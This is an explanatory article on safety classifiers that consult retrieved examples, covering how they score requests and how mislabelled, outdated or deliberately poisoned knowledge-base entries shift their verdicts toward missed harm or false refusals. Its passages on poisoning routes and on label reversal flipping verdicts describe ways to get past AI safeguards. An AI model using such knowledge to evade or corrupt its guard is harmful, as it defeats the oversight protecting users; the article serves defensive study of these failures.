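# Safety classifiers that rely on retrieved examples: what noisy, outdated or poisoned knowledge bases do to them

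## What is a safety classifier with a knowledge base, and why build one?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate program that labels requests to a large language model, or the model's responses, as safe or unsafe. The system refuses requests labeled unsafe without passing them to the model, and it withholds responses labeled unsafe. Chatbot providers add a classifier because the model's own safety training leaves gaps. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a harmful request so that the model complies.

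Some safety classifiers search a knowledge base before each decision. The knowledge base, which many papers call a library or a memory, stores entries such as written rules or past requests labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Operators build these classifiers mainly because they can change the verdicts by editing the entries, without any training. This is also the weak point, because anything else that alters the entries can change the verdicts too.

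### Why fixed weights fall behind

Most safety classifiers store everything they have learned in their weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual method. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a written policy, and train the classifier on them. The classifier is never given the text of the policy. It only learns to tell the safe examples from the unsafe ones, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes.

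Attacks change too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. People wrote these jailbreaks by hand and shared them online three years ago, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast a detector would get worse today, but one that is never updated probably still does.

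Retraining a classifier by hand for each new threat is slow. At Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, one group used to find the attack, analysts triaged it, annotators labelled fresh data, and engineers retrained and redeployed the classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took from a few days to a couple of weeks per threat, and that the team could handle three or four threats a month. By contrast, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system from Meta, says that a change to its knowledge base takes minutes to hours, depending on how fast the new entries can be indexed. Microsoft offers customers both methods in *Custom categories*. The "standard" version trains a model on at least 50 examples for up to several hours, while the "rapid" version, meant for incidents already under way, matches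 new text against stored content by similarity.

The difference is clearest when the policy changes. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the social network Xiaohongshu, before and after a policy revision that changed the correct label of 10,000 of them. A fine-tuned model's precision (the share of its labels that were right, averaged over four risk levels) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%. Their system, which decides by looking up stored cases, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% after they edited the labels in the store. Their version of Class-RAG also had an editable library but fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, so a knowledge base does not guarantee that a classifier will adapt well to a new policy.

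The two serious alternatives to a knowledge base are faster retraining and giving the classifier the whole written policy with every request. Ming and colleagues have automated most of Sangfor's retraining cycle, which now takes 16 to 24 hours for a new threat, with about two hours of human effort. This reduces a knowledge base's speed advantage over retraining from weeks to less than a day. Whether that matters depends on how fast an attack spreads. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own labels and cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of harmless requests. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads the whole policy with each request. OpenAI concedes that this is slow and takes a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Ming and colleagues also object that a guard that stores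 past attacks must encounter an attack before it can store it, and handles variants poorly.

### One request, step by step

Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an image-generation prompt that describes a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue.

The system first uses a separate embedding model to turn the request into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. The model gives texts with similar content vectors that lie close together. The operator has already computed an embedding for every entry in the knowledge base. In a step called top-k retrieval, the system compares the request's vector with the stored ones, usually by the cosine of the angle between them or by distance, and fetches the k most similar entries. In the surgeon example, k is four, and all four entries are about surgeons with instruments in their hands. Two are labeled "unsafe"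 and two are labeled "safe".

The system then assembles the context, which means joining the request and the retrieved entries into one text, and the classifier produces a verdict from that text. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, write the steps compactly. If x is the request, D the knowledge base and R the retrieval function, then

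D(x) = R(x; D), and the verdict is ŷ = F(x, D(x)),

where D(x) is the set of k retrieved entries and F is the classifier. The weights inside F stay the same from one request to the next. Everything that an operator, an accident or an intruder can change quickly sits in D.

The extra text can supply a fact that the classifier lacks. Guo and colleagues describe a music app user who asks for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier may flag this request as unsafe if the title was not in its training data, but an entry that identifies the title as a song shows that the request is harmless.

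The surgeon request is harder to classify. One retrieved entry labelled "unsafe" describes a steady hand guiding the scalpel in delicate surgery, with the explanation that such a scene might trigger self-harm. Another, labelled "safe", describes a confident hand doing nearly the same thing. The training data labels the new request "unsafe", though many people would disagree. Whichever answer is right, some of the retrieved entries are misleading neighbours, meaning entries that resemble the request but have the opposite correct label. Embeddings capture similarity in subject and wording, but harmfulness often depends on something else.

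Some systems retrieve material other than labelled requests. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that retrieves written policy documents and uses them to classify hate speech. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a related design with no separate classifier, in which the answering model receives the retrieved examples of safe refusals directly. Results from that design apply to safety classifiers only by analogy.

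### How researchers score the verdicts

Two rates measure a classifier's errors. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, and the false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks. Many papers report the attack success rate (ASR) instead of the missed-harm rate, and the two can differ slightly. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guard with a growing memory, counts an attack as successful when the harmful prompt gets an answer, so refusals by the answering model itself also lower its ASR.

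Either rate is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Choi and colleagues therefore combine them into one score:

F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)).

A guard that blocks everything or admits everything scores 0. In one test, Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta with fixed weights, let through 41.6% of attacks and refused 3.4% of harmless requests, for a score of 72.8%. Other papers compute F1 from precision and recall in the usual way, so F1 scores from different papers are not comparable.

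Some classifiers output a probability instead of a label, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which a request counts as unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it, the AUPRC, ranges from 0 to 1. A high AUPRC means the classifier ranks unsafe requests above safe ones, but it does not determine how many harmless users the classifier will turn away at a given cut-off.

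Unlike these scores, the flip rate isolates the effect of the knowledge base. It is the share of cases in which the verdict changes when only the retrieved text changes.

### How retrieved entries act on the verdict

The simplest design has no trained classifier at all. Buonocore and Parimbelli (2025), in *RAR* (Retrieval Augmented Rejection), start from an ordinary question-answering system that looks up documents, and add "negative documents" to its store. These are texts that resemble malicious requests and carry a flag. If a user's question retrieves enough of them, the system refuses. The operator can define "enough" in several ways:

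- by count, for example at least two flagged documents among the top five;
- by rank, for example any flagged document among the top three;
- by score, when the similarity or the average ranking of the flagged documents passes a set value.

The two researchers borrowed the idea from an attack, in which a planted document makes such a system refuse legitimate questions.

They tested RAR on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 potentially harmful questions and conversations on 98 subtopics, keeping a tenth of each subtopic for the test. They set one threshold at half of the retrieved documents and the other at first place in the ranking. They compared RAR with Llama Guard 3 and with the built-in refusals of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model.

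| System | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests admitted |
|---|---|---|
| RAR | 88.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 93.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.5% | 97.8% |
| RAR, then Claude | 90.8% | 71.9% |

RAR blocked the most harm of any single system, but it also had by far the highest false refusal rate, at 27%. The test favored RAR. For each subtopic, a language model without safety training had written a negative document describing the intent behind the unsafe questions, so the knowledge base was almost guaranteed to cover the test. Buonocore and Parimbelli name coverage as the key limitation, because the system is only as good as its collection of negative documents.

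CaseLaw also applies a fixed rule, on a much larger scale. It retrieves 16 cases from a library of 40,000 to vote on a new post's label. Lu and colleagues calibrate a similarity threshold for each case beforehand, and a case votes only if the post meets its threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. With a rule like this, anyone can work out from the retrieved cases why the classifier reached its verdict and exactly how many bad entries would have reversed it.

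In Class-RAG, a language model reads the retrieved entries and classifies the request. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, on prompts that contained retrieved examples. For every request, the system fetches the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones, each with its label and a short explanation. A vote among the four would always tie, so the model has to weigh which examples fit the request better. During training it also learned to cite the example it relied on and give its reasoning, but in use it produces a single word, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as the score.

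The library holds 7,050 entries, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe. They come from CoPro, a public collection of unsafe prompts and harmless rewrites of them, grouped by concept. For each concept, the researchers used the K-means algorithm to sort the safe prompts into seven clusters by similarity, and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the explanations. People did not check each one, and one of the printed examples has an error message where its explanation should be.

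Llama-3-8B reached a perfect AUPRC of 1.000 on clean CoPro prompts with or without the library. The library mattered more on I2P++, an unfamiliar dataset that mixes unsafe image prompts from another source with ordinary captions. There, Class-RAG scored only 0.235 with its original library, averaged over clean prompts and eight kinds of disguise such as typos and split words. Adding 212 new entries raised this to 0.501, and adding 1,691 raised it to 0.677, with no retraining. The new entries came from the same two datasets as the test prompts, which probably helps a good deal. Even so, this is direct evidence that a few hundred entries can change what a safety classifier does. Wrong entries can change it too, since swapping the labels in the library also swapped most verdicts on safe prompts.

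More recent systems fill the knowledge base themselves, with distilled rules or cases that accumulate during use. Several guard AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a database. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) retrieves similar past cases and uses them as patterns for writing a short program that allows or denies the agent's action. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores safety checks in memory for each type of action, and two language models revise, merge or delete those checks as the system runs. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate stores of jailbreak prompts, attack strategies and harmful responses. It collects new material from the web and adds any attack that its first check missed and its second check caught.

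Such stores can start empty. The rule memory in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) does, and it gains rules only after failures. The system consults at most two of them per request. Chang and colleagues also started GuardrailAgent with an empty store in one experiment, and its detection rate on incoming prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. With a full store, its detection rate was 93.1% on one of the three models it protected, and it wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. No person has to approve an entry before it takes effect, which explains why these systems can improve quickly and accounts for much of the worry about them.

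### How a knowledge base goes bad

Lu and colleagues write that their results depend on the accuracy, coverage, balance and freshness of the case library. Shortcomings in these qualities have three causes.

The most common cause of wrong labels in a knowledge base is accident. An annotator misreads the policy, two annotators disagree on a borderline case, or an automatic step stores the wrong label. Label noise means entries whose stored label is wrong by accident, and the label-flip rate is their share of the knowledge base. Systems that learn from users are exposed to label noise by design. For example, *LiSA* (2026) builds its memory from a small number of user reports, some of which are mistaken.

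Entries can also become outdated, meaning that they were correct when stored but no longer fit the current policy, language or attacks. After the policy revision at Xiaohongshu, the correct label changed for one post in five, and any of those posts stored in the knowledge base would have kept counting toward the old label until somebody updated it. An outdated entry can't be identified from its contents alone, because the text is intact and the label was once correct.

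The third cause is poisoning, the deliberate insertion or alteration of entries to change verdicts. An attacker needs a way to reach the entries, such as write access to the store, a feedback button whose reports become entries, or a public source that the system collects from. GuardrailAgent, for example, chooses public datasets partly by their popularity, as a rough sign of quality. To tell a poisoned entry from an honest mistake, an operator needs its provenance, the record of where it came from and who vetted it, because the classifier receives the same text in either case.

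Any of these causes can make the classifier allow harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Storing a harmful request as "safe" makes it easier for similar requests to get through, while storing a harmless one as "unsafe" leads to refusals for people who ask about the same subject. In RAR, even correct entries can affect the verdict, because every harmless document that enters the top results displaces a flagged one. Buonocore and Parimbelli recommend adding harmless documents to fix false refusals, but adding too many would let some harmful requests through.

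A single missed harm is usually worse than a single false refusal, but false refusals add up because most traffic is harmless. Anthropic tested the classifier system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. If a batch of bad entries in a knowledge base raised such a rate to 1%, refusals would increase twentyfold.

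## How closely does the classifier follow what it retrieves?

A bad entry does more damage the more the classifier relies on retrieved text rather than on what it learned in training. A classifier that follows correct entries closely enough to be updated quickly through its knowledge base is likely to follow wrong entries closely too.

### Class-RAG with every label reversed

Chen and colleagues tested this by reversing every label in Class-RAG's library and deleting the explanations. They left the classifier's weights unchanged and ran it on test prompts from CoPro, which was also the source of the library and the training prompts.

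With the original library, the classifier correctly labeled all 9,076 unsafe prompts and all but three of the 8,184 safe prompts. With the reversed library, it changed its label to "unsafe" for 8,142 of the safe prompts, but to "safe" for only 1,115 of the unsafe prompts. The false refusal rate therefore rose from 0.04% to 99.5%, and the missed-harm rate rose from zero to 12.3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the safety training of Llama 3, the model underneath Class-RAG. They think this training left the model with a memory of unsafe content, so it still recognizes a harmful prompt when similar examples are labeled "safe". They also say the weak response to safe examples should be fixed. An operator who adds "safe" entries to stop false refusals needs the classifier to follow them.

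The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by repeating the experiment with a model that had no safety training. Class-RAG's own training may also have contributed. It included about 61,000 correctly labeled CoPro prompts, so the classifier could have recognized many harmful test prompts without the library. On I2P++, a dataset it had not trained on, it ranked unsafe prompts poorly without retrieved examples. If familiarity with CoPro kept most "unsafe" verdicts from changing, retrieved examples would probably change the classifier's verdicts more often on unfamiliar kinds of harm. Familiarity can't fully explain the result, though, because the training prompts also included safe ones, and the verdicts on safe prompts nearly all changed.

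The test is also a poor measure of how ordinary labelling errors affect the classifier. Every label in the library was wrong, so every prompt came with four wrong examples. In a library with a few wrong labels, a request would usually retrieve some correct entries alongside any wrong one. Chen and colleagues also left out the explanations, which normally support the labels and which the classifier had learned to use together with them. They do not report a run with correct labels and no explanations, which would have shown how much the missing explanations mattered. Leaving out the explanations is unlikely to have reversed nearly every safe verdict by itself, but it may have affected the size of the asymmetry.

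### The same reliance makes updates work

The 1,691 new entries raised Class-RAG's average score on I2P++ and helped even more on the undisguised prompts, where its AUPRC rose from 0.229 to 0.791. Class-RAG was already strong on Unsafe Diffusion, the other dataset that supplied new entries, and its AUPRC there rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

Without any retrieved examples, however, Class-RAG scored 0.377 on I2P++ and 0.959 on Unsafe Diffusion, which was better than it did with the original library. Chen and colleagues had not tampered with that library, but it came from a different dataset. The entries closest to an I2P++ prompt were often too different from it to be useful, yet they evidently still affected the classifier's output.

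Chen and colleagues then varied how many examples the classifier received from the enlarged library, always retrieving equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. The averages below include the disguised prompts.

| Retrieved examples | I2P++, undisguised | I2P++, average | Unsafe Diffusion, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
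| 6 | 0.838 | 0.715 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.839 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

The first two examples account for almost four-fifths of the average gain on I2P++. Further examples help less, and the gain levels off at around eight, while each one lengthens the input and increases the compute needed to run the classifier. Because most of the gain comes from the nearest safe entry and the nearest unsafe one, a wrong label on either probably does more harm than a wrong label further down the ranking, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

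### When language models follow wrong examples

Class-RAG relies on in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few labeled examples in its input without any change to its weights. Researchers have studied wrong labels in this setting for years, mostly on tasks other than safety. A well-known 2022 experiment by Sewon Min and colleagues found that random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that models take the format of the task from the examples and the answers from what they learned in training.

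More recent experiments show that the pattern of errors matters greatly. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, eight examples of simple tasks such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Random labels did limited harm, but when all eight examples carried the same label and it was wrong for the test item, accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. In the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight examples carried that label and zero when all eight did. One correct example restored accuracy from zero to 100% if it came last, just before the test item, but had no effect if it came first.

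These were toy tasks, and most of the models had no training in following instructions. When Liu tested an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters in its normal chat format, the gap between misleading and balanced examples shrank to 18 percentage points. The position effect doesn't explain Class-RAG's asymmetry either. Its input lists the unsafe examples first and the safe ones last, so a preference for the last example would have pushed Class-RAG's verdicts toward "safe".

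Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested systematically reversed labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. One task was detecting hate speech, which is closer to the work of a safety classifier. Google's Gemma 3 12B classified 75.1% of the texts correctly after eight correctly labeled examples and 43.1% after eight reversed ones. A single reversed example did little damage. Accuracy was 65.4%, compared with 67.5% after one correctly labeled example.

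The base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes a useful comparison with the instruction-tuned version, which Meta had also trained to behave safely.

| Accuracy on hate speech | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 40.5% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.4% | 66.8% | 53.7% |

The reversed labels harmed the instruction-tuned model much less, as Chen and colleagues' explanation would predict. But correct examples barely helped it either, so it may have been less influenced by examples of any kind. The figures also don't separate hateful texts from harmless ones, so they can't show whether the reversed labels had less effect mainly on the hateful ones.

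Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot learn a reversed meaning for a label. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but an answer counts towards this rate only if it matches both the true label and the reversed label, which is impossible. The accuracy figures are more informative, because with two possible labels, an accuracy of 34.6% means that the base model gave the reversed label about two times in three. Two other 2025 papers also found that models respond to reversed labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, models of several designs learned them from examples, and in *Learn to Select*, they substantially affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

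### Are larger models easier to mislead?

Evidence suggests that a larger model is no better at ignoring wrong examples, even though it knows more. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *DemoShapley*, developed a method for scoring how much each example helps or hurts a model's accuracy. They took 100 examples of toxic and non-toxic text, mislabeled ten of them, and ranked all 100 from most harmful to most helpful. The mislabeled examples had an average rank of 22.3 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 35.4 for the smaller GPT-J-6B, which means they did more damage to the larger model, relative to the other examples. On a second dataset, about people's incomes, the average ranks were 24.2 and 32.4.

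Xie and colleagues infer that larger models can set aside their prior knowledge when the examples contradict it, while smaller models tend to fall back on it. They cite a 2023 study by Jerry Wei and colleagues that found the same pattern. Their own evidence is thin because it rests on ten wrong labels per dataset and on two old models that differ in more than size. With a second version of their scoring method, the difference on toxic text almost disappeared (23.3 and 24.1).

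*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reports a better test. It used political texts, but the setup was much like a classifier with a knowledge base. For each text, the system retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar labeled examples and gave them to a language model. The researchers then swapped two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", throughout the examples and left the texts and their order unchanged. They counted how often the model's answer changed from one of the two labels to the other. In some runs, they also gave the model written definitions of the categories with the correct labels attached.

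| Answers that switched | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with definitions | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | Llama-3.3-70B, with definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |
| Protest reports | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Political violence | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |

With examples alone, the larger model switched more often than the smaller one on all three datasets, but with definitions it switched less often on two of them. So the larger model seems to follow its input more closely, whether examples or rules. For a safety classifier, this suggests that a written policy placed beside the retrieved examples could limit the damage from wrong labels, though not dependably, since definitions made little difference on the reports of political violence.

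In the same experiments, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories but kept the old labels on the examples. Measured against the new definitions, Llama-3.3-70B scored an F1 of only 0.392 on the reports of political violence. Relabeling the same examples to match the new definitions raised its score to 0.793. An operator who rewrites a safety policy but leaves the old examples in the knowledge base could therefore end up with a classifier that still applies much of the old policy.

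Mishra and colleagues also compared the language models with a simple vote among the labels of the retrieved examples. On two of the three datasets, the vote alone achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral-7B gained from retrieval. When the retrieved labels were unanimous, the vote did at least as well as either language model. The models were most useful when the labels were divided. On the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels were most evenly matched, Mistral-7B got 47.6% right, compared with 28.9% for the vote.

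A language model is therefore least likely to correct the retrieved labels when they all agree, which is also when Liu found the largest losses. Class-RAG prevents unanimous labels by always fetching two safe and two unsafe entries, but a system that fetches the nearest entries regardless of label can retrieve a set that all agrees. Even a balanced set did not prevent safe prompts from being misclassified in the reversed-library test, where the most similar examples usually had the wrong label.

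### Guard models that resist the supplied text

Some safety classifiers depend much less on the text they receive. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested guard models that read a list of written rules with each request. They took requests that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specifically to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%.

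Like Class-RAG, DynaGuard did not readily become more permissive. But its verdicts did not depend entirely on a built-in idea of harm. When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all the models they tested mostly defaulted to "safe". When inapplicable rules remained, they may have been enough to keep DynaGuard checking for violations. The order of the rules also mattered, as shuffling them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

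In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written policy with past decisions as guidance for moderating posts on Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples of earlier decisions. The difference means little because the sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, but either kind of guidance can evidently work. Llama Guard scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Supplying the full policy did not close the gap, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard is hard to steer.

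That would make such a model a poor choice for a system that operators want to update through its knowledge base. The model's verdicts can still be unstable, too. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests changed about 11% of verdicts on average across five guard models, three of them versions of Llama Guard.

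## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

A knowledge base can mislead a classifier without any attacker. Some entries are wrong or broken from the start. The classifier can also retrieve correct entries for requests they don't fit, and entries that were once correct can become outdated. Even harmless text unrelated to safety can change the classifier's verdict.

### Wrong and broken records

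One of Class-RAG's published test prompts shows several of these faults at once. It is a request for a picture of a clock tower behind a building, disguised with stray spaces inside the words. Class-RAG retrieved two entries labeled "unsafe" and two labeled "safe", and none of the four mentions a clock, a tower or a building. One of the entries labeled "unsafe" describes a "weathered graybeard" telling stories about his youth, which seems harmless. This is the entry with the error message "fail to query metagen" in place of its explanation.

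The other unsafe entry is about an "old fart" who hobbles with a cane. According to its explanation, the text has no explicit sexual content, but the phrase could come across as vulgar. Such weak reasons are likely because Chen and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B each text with its label and asked it to justify the label, without asking whether the label was right. A wrong label can therefore come with a plausible explanation, and Class-RAG was trained to use these explanations.

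Many labels are not clearly right or wrong. The training data for a comparison model in the same paper includes a sentence, labeled "unsafe", about an engraved knife that becomes a family heirloom. Chen and colleagues note that annotators often disagree about borderline content because they interpret the policy differently. A knowledge base that many people have labeled may contain incompatible interpretations, and a single request can retrieve examples that reflect more than one of them.

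The number of wrong labels depends on how entries are labeled and checked. For CaseLaw, Lu and colleagues had 20 senior moderators label the posts, double-checked a random tenth of each batch, and accepted the batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. An accepted batch could still have disputed labels on almost one post in twenty. Automatic labeling can be much less accurate. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that stores a language model's past verdicts and gives them to the model as precedents when it judges similar actions. When the guard stored these verdicts unchecked, only 70% of them were correct, and the memory improved accuracy by two percentage points.

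Occasional labeling errors do little harm if they are scattered. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong at random, and a classifier takes a majority vote among the five nearest entries, which would otherwise all be labeled correctly. At least one of the five labels will be wrong for 23% of requests, but three or more will be wrong, reversing the verdict, for only 0.12%. If the five entries are near-copies that somebody labeled together, however, their labels are either all right or all wrong, and the vote fails for 5% of requests.

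Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can amplify errors in this way. When they raised the share of near-duplicates from zero to 75% in a library fixed at 40,000 cases, the average F1 across the four risk levels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. Lost variety can't fully explain the drop, because the duplicated library still had 17,240 distinct groups of cases, yet it did worse than a library of only 5,000 distinct cases, which scored 72.3%. The copies probably displaced more useful cases from the vote.

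A library can also cause errors when every label is correct but some labels are much more common than others. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, F1 fell to 69.3%, and recall on the label the system recognized least well fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. A library built from user reports or moderators' finds could easily become this unbalanced.

Neither these experiments nor the reversed-library test of Class-RAG shows what a few percent of wrong labels would do.

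### Similar wording, opposite intent

Guo and colleagues, who built a retrieval-based classifier at Apple, give the example of a user who writes "I don't like the black color". The system may retrieve a racist remark about Black people in almost the same words. The remark is correctly labelled "unsafe", but that label is wrong for the user's message.

This happens because embeddings mainly capture subject and wording. Whether a remark is harmful may depend on its target, or on whether the speaker endorses or condemns an idea, and one word can change either with little effect on the embedding.

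Sometimes a harmless command and a harmful one have the same text. Yang's example is "kubectl get secret", which retrieves passwords and keys from a system that runs software on many servers. An engineer may use it to fix a fault, or an intruder may use it to steal the credentials. If both type exactly the same command, the embeddings are identical too, and only information about the context can separate the two uses.

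Guo and colleagues measured how often labels conflict in practice. They paired requests from five safety datasets with stored entries at a similarity threshold of 0.85 and compared the labels.

| Dataset | Safe request, unsafe entry | Unsafe request, safe entry | All mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynahate | 35% | 36% | 71% |
| ToxiGen | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Prosocial | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| WildMix | 0% | 5% | 5% |
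| ToxicChat | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The figure for ToxicChat looks better than it is. In 85% of its pairs, both the request and the entry were safe, so most matches were easy. Among the pairs with an unsafe request, about one in 15 had a safe entry, compared with about one in ten for WildMix.

On Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset, the label of a retrieved entry differs from the correct one 71% of the time. Guo and colleagues blame annotation noise and an imbalance between the labels, but noise alone can't explain so high a rate, because even random labels would match about half the time. A likelier cause is that the dataset's creators asked annotators to write texts that fooled a hate-speech detector, and then to make small edits that usually reversed the correct label. Dynahate therefore contains many near-identical texts with opposite labels, and is probably close to a worst case for retrieval.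 In one of Guo and colleagues' experiments, retrieval lowered accuracy on Dynahate, though training on corrupted examples recovered most of the loss.

Raising the similarity threshold to keep out misleading neighbours quickly leaves the classifier with no retrieved examples for many requests. At a threshold of 0.85, only 14% of requests in WildMix and 0.5% in WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, had a similar enough entry. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raised coverage to at least 97% on five of the six datasets compared, but it also admits entries that are much less relevant to the request.

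A strict similarity threshold also excludes many useful entries but keeps the most misleading ones, which often differ from the request by only a word or two. Dynahate, which had by far the most mismatches, also had the highest coverage (59%) at a threshold of 0.85.

Guo and colleagues published the label comparison for only one threshold, so another might work. Yang varied the threshold in a version of AgentTrust that reused the verdict on the most similar past action. On actions whose danger depends on intent, this version was right about 58% of the time, and restricting it to the closest matches did not make it reliable. Two similarity measures gave much the same result. The test used a curated collection with many attacks that look like routine work, so reused verdicts may do better on ordinary traffic.

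Changing what the system compares seems more promising than changing the threshold. CaseLaw uses a model called NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts, to extract a post's suspicious phrases, main claim, topic and type of expression. The system then embeds the result instead of the post itself. The table gives the precision on safe items for three kinds of embedded text.

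| Text that the system embeds | Xiaohongshu posts | CoPro prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| Language model's summary | 73.0% | 68.2% |
| NoteCap's extract | 85.6% | 85.4% |

The extraction step can also introduce errors. Lu and colleagues had several general-purpose models process the same posts five times each. The set of five nearest cases changed between runs for 11.6% of safe posts with GPT-6.1-sol and 22.6% with Qwen-3.8-Max. NoteCap's sets never changed. With a less consistent extractor, the same request can retrieve different entries from one run to the next, even if nobody has edited the knowledge base.

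Better embeddings will not remove every clash between the labels of similar cases, and some guards have ways to handle those that remain. The guard in *LiSA*, for example, keeps separate, narrow rules for groups of similar cases with mixed labels.

### Entries that go out of date

A change in policy can reverse the correct label of a stored case. New slang can keep the search from finding relevant examples. If a library's entries about suicide all predate "unalive", a euphemism that spread on social media, the search may retrieve nothing useful for a request that contains it. New attacks can also put a familiar harmful request in a form that resembles no stored example.

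Few studies have directly measured these effects on safety classifiers with knowledge bases. The closest measurement comes from Lu and colleagues' experiment on social media moderation, which simulated a policy change. Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions to the rules on hostility between men and women, including one for posts that only give legal information and one for factual discussion of a single person. One of the systems compared was a language model that received retrieved cases from the original library, whose labels the researchers deliberately left unchanged. The table gives each system's precision, averaged over the four risk levels.

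| System | Before the change | After the change | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with retrieved cases, old labels kept | 64.9% | 54.1% | −10.8 |
| Llama Guard, no retrieved cases | 58.8% | 50.3% | −8.5 |
| Language model with policy information, no retrieved cases | 49.8% | 45.9% | −3.9 |

The language model without cases also lost almost four points, which suggests that the new rules were harder to apply. The outdated labels may therefore account for about seven of the 10.8 points. This estimate is rough because the systems differ in other ways. Lu and colleagues did not run CaseLaw's own voting method with the old labels, which would have been the cleanest test.

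Even so, the model with the outdated library did better than the one with no cases at all. Four-fifths of the labels were still correct, so deleting the whole library would have been a mistake.

All four exemptions lowered the risk level of posts, so the old labels made the system too strict. Precision at the middle risk level fell from 64.6% to 47.6%, probably because the system kept assigning that level to posts the new policy treats more leniently. If a policy became stricter, outdated entries would cause the system to allow content that the operator now wants to block. This experiment did not test that more dangerous error.

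Classifiers without a library can also be slow to adopt a new policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that existing image guards often recognize risky content without reliably following a changed policy.

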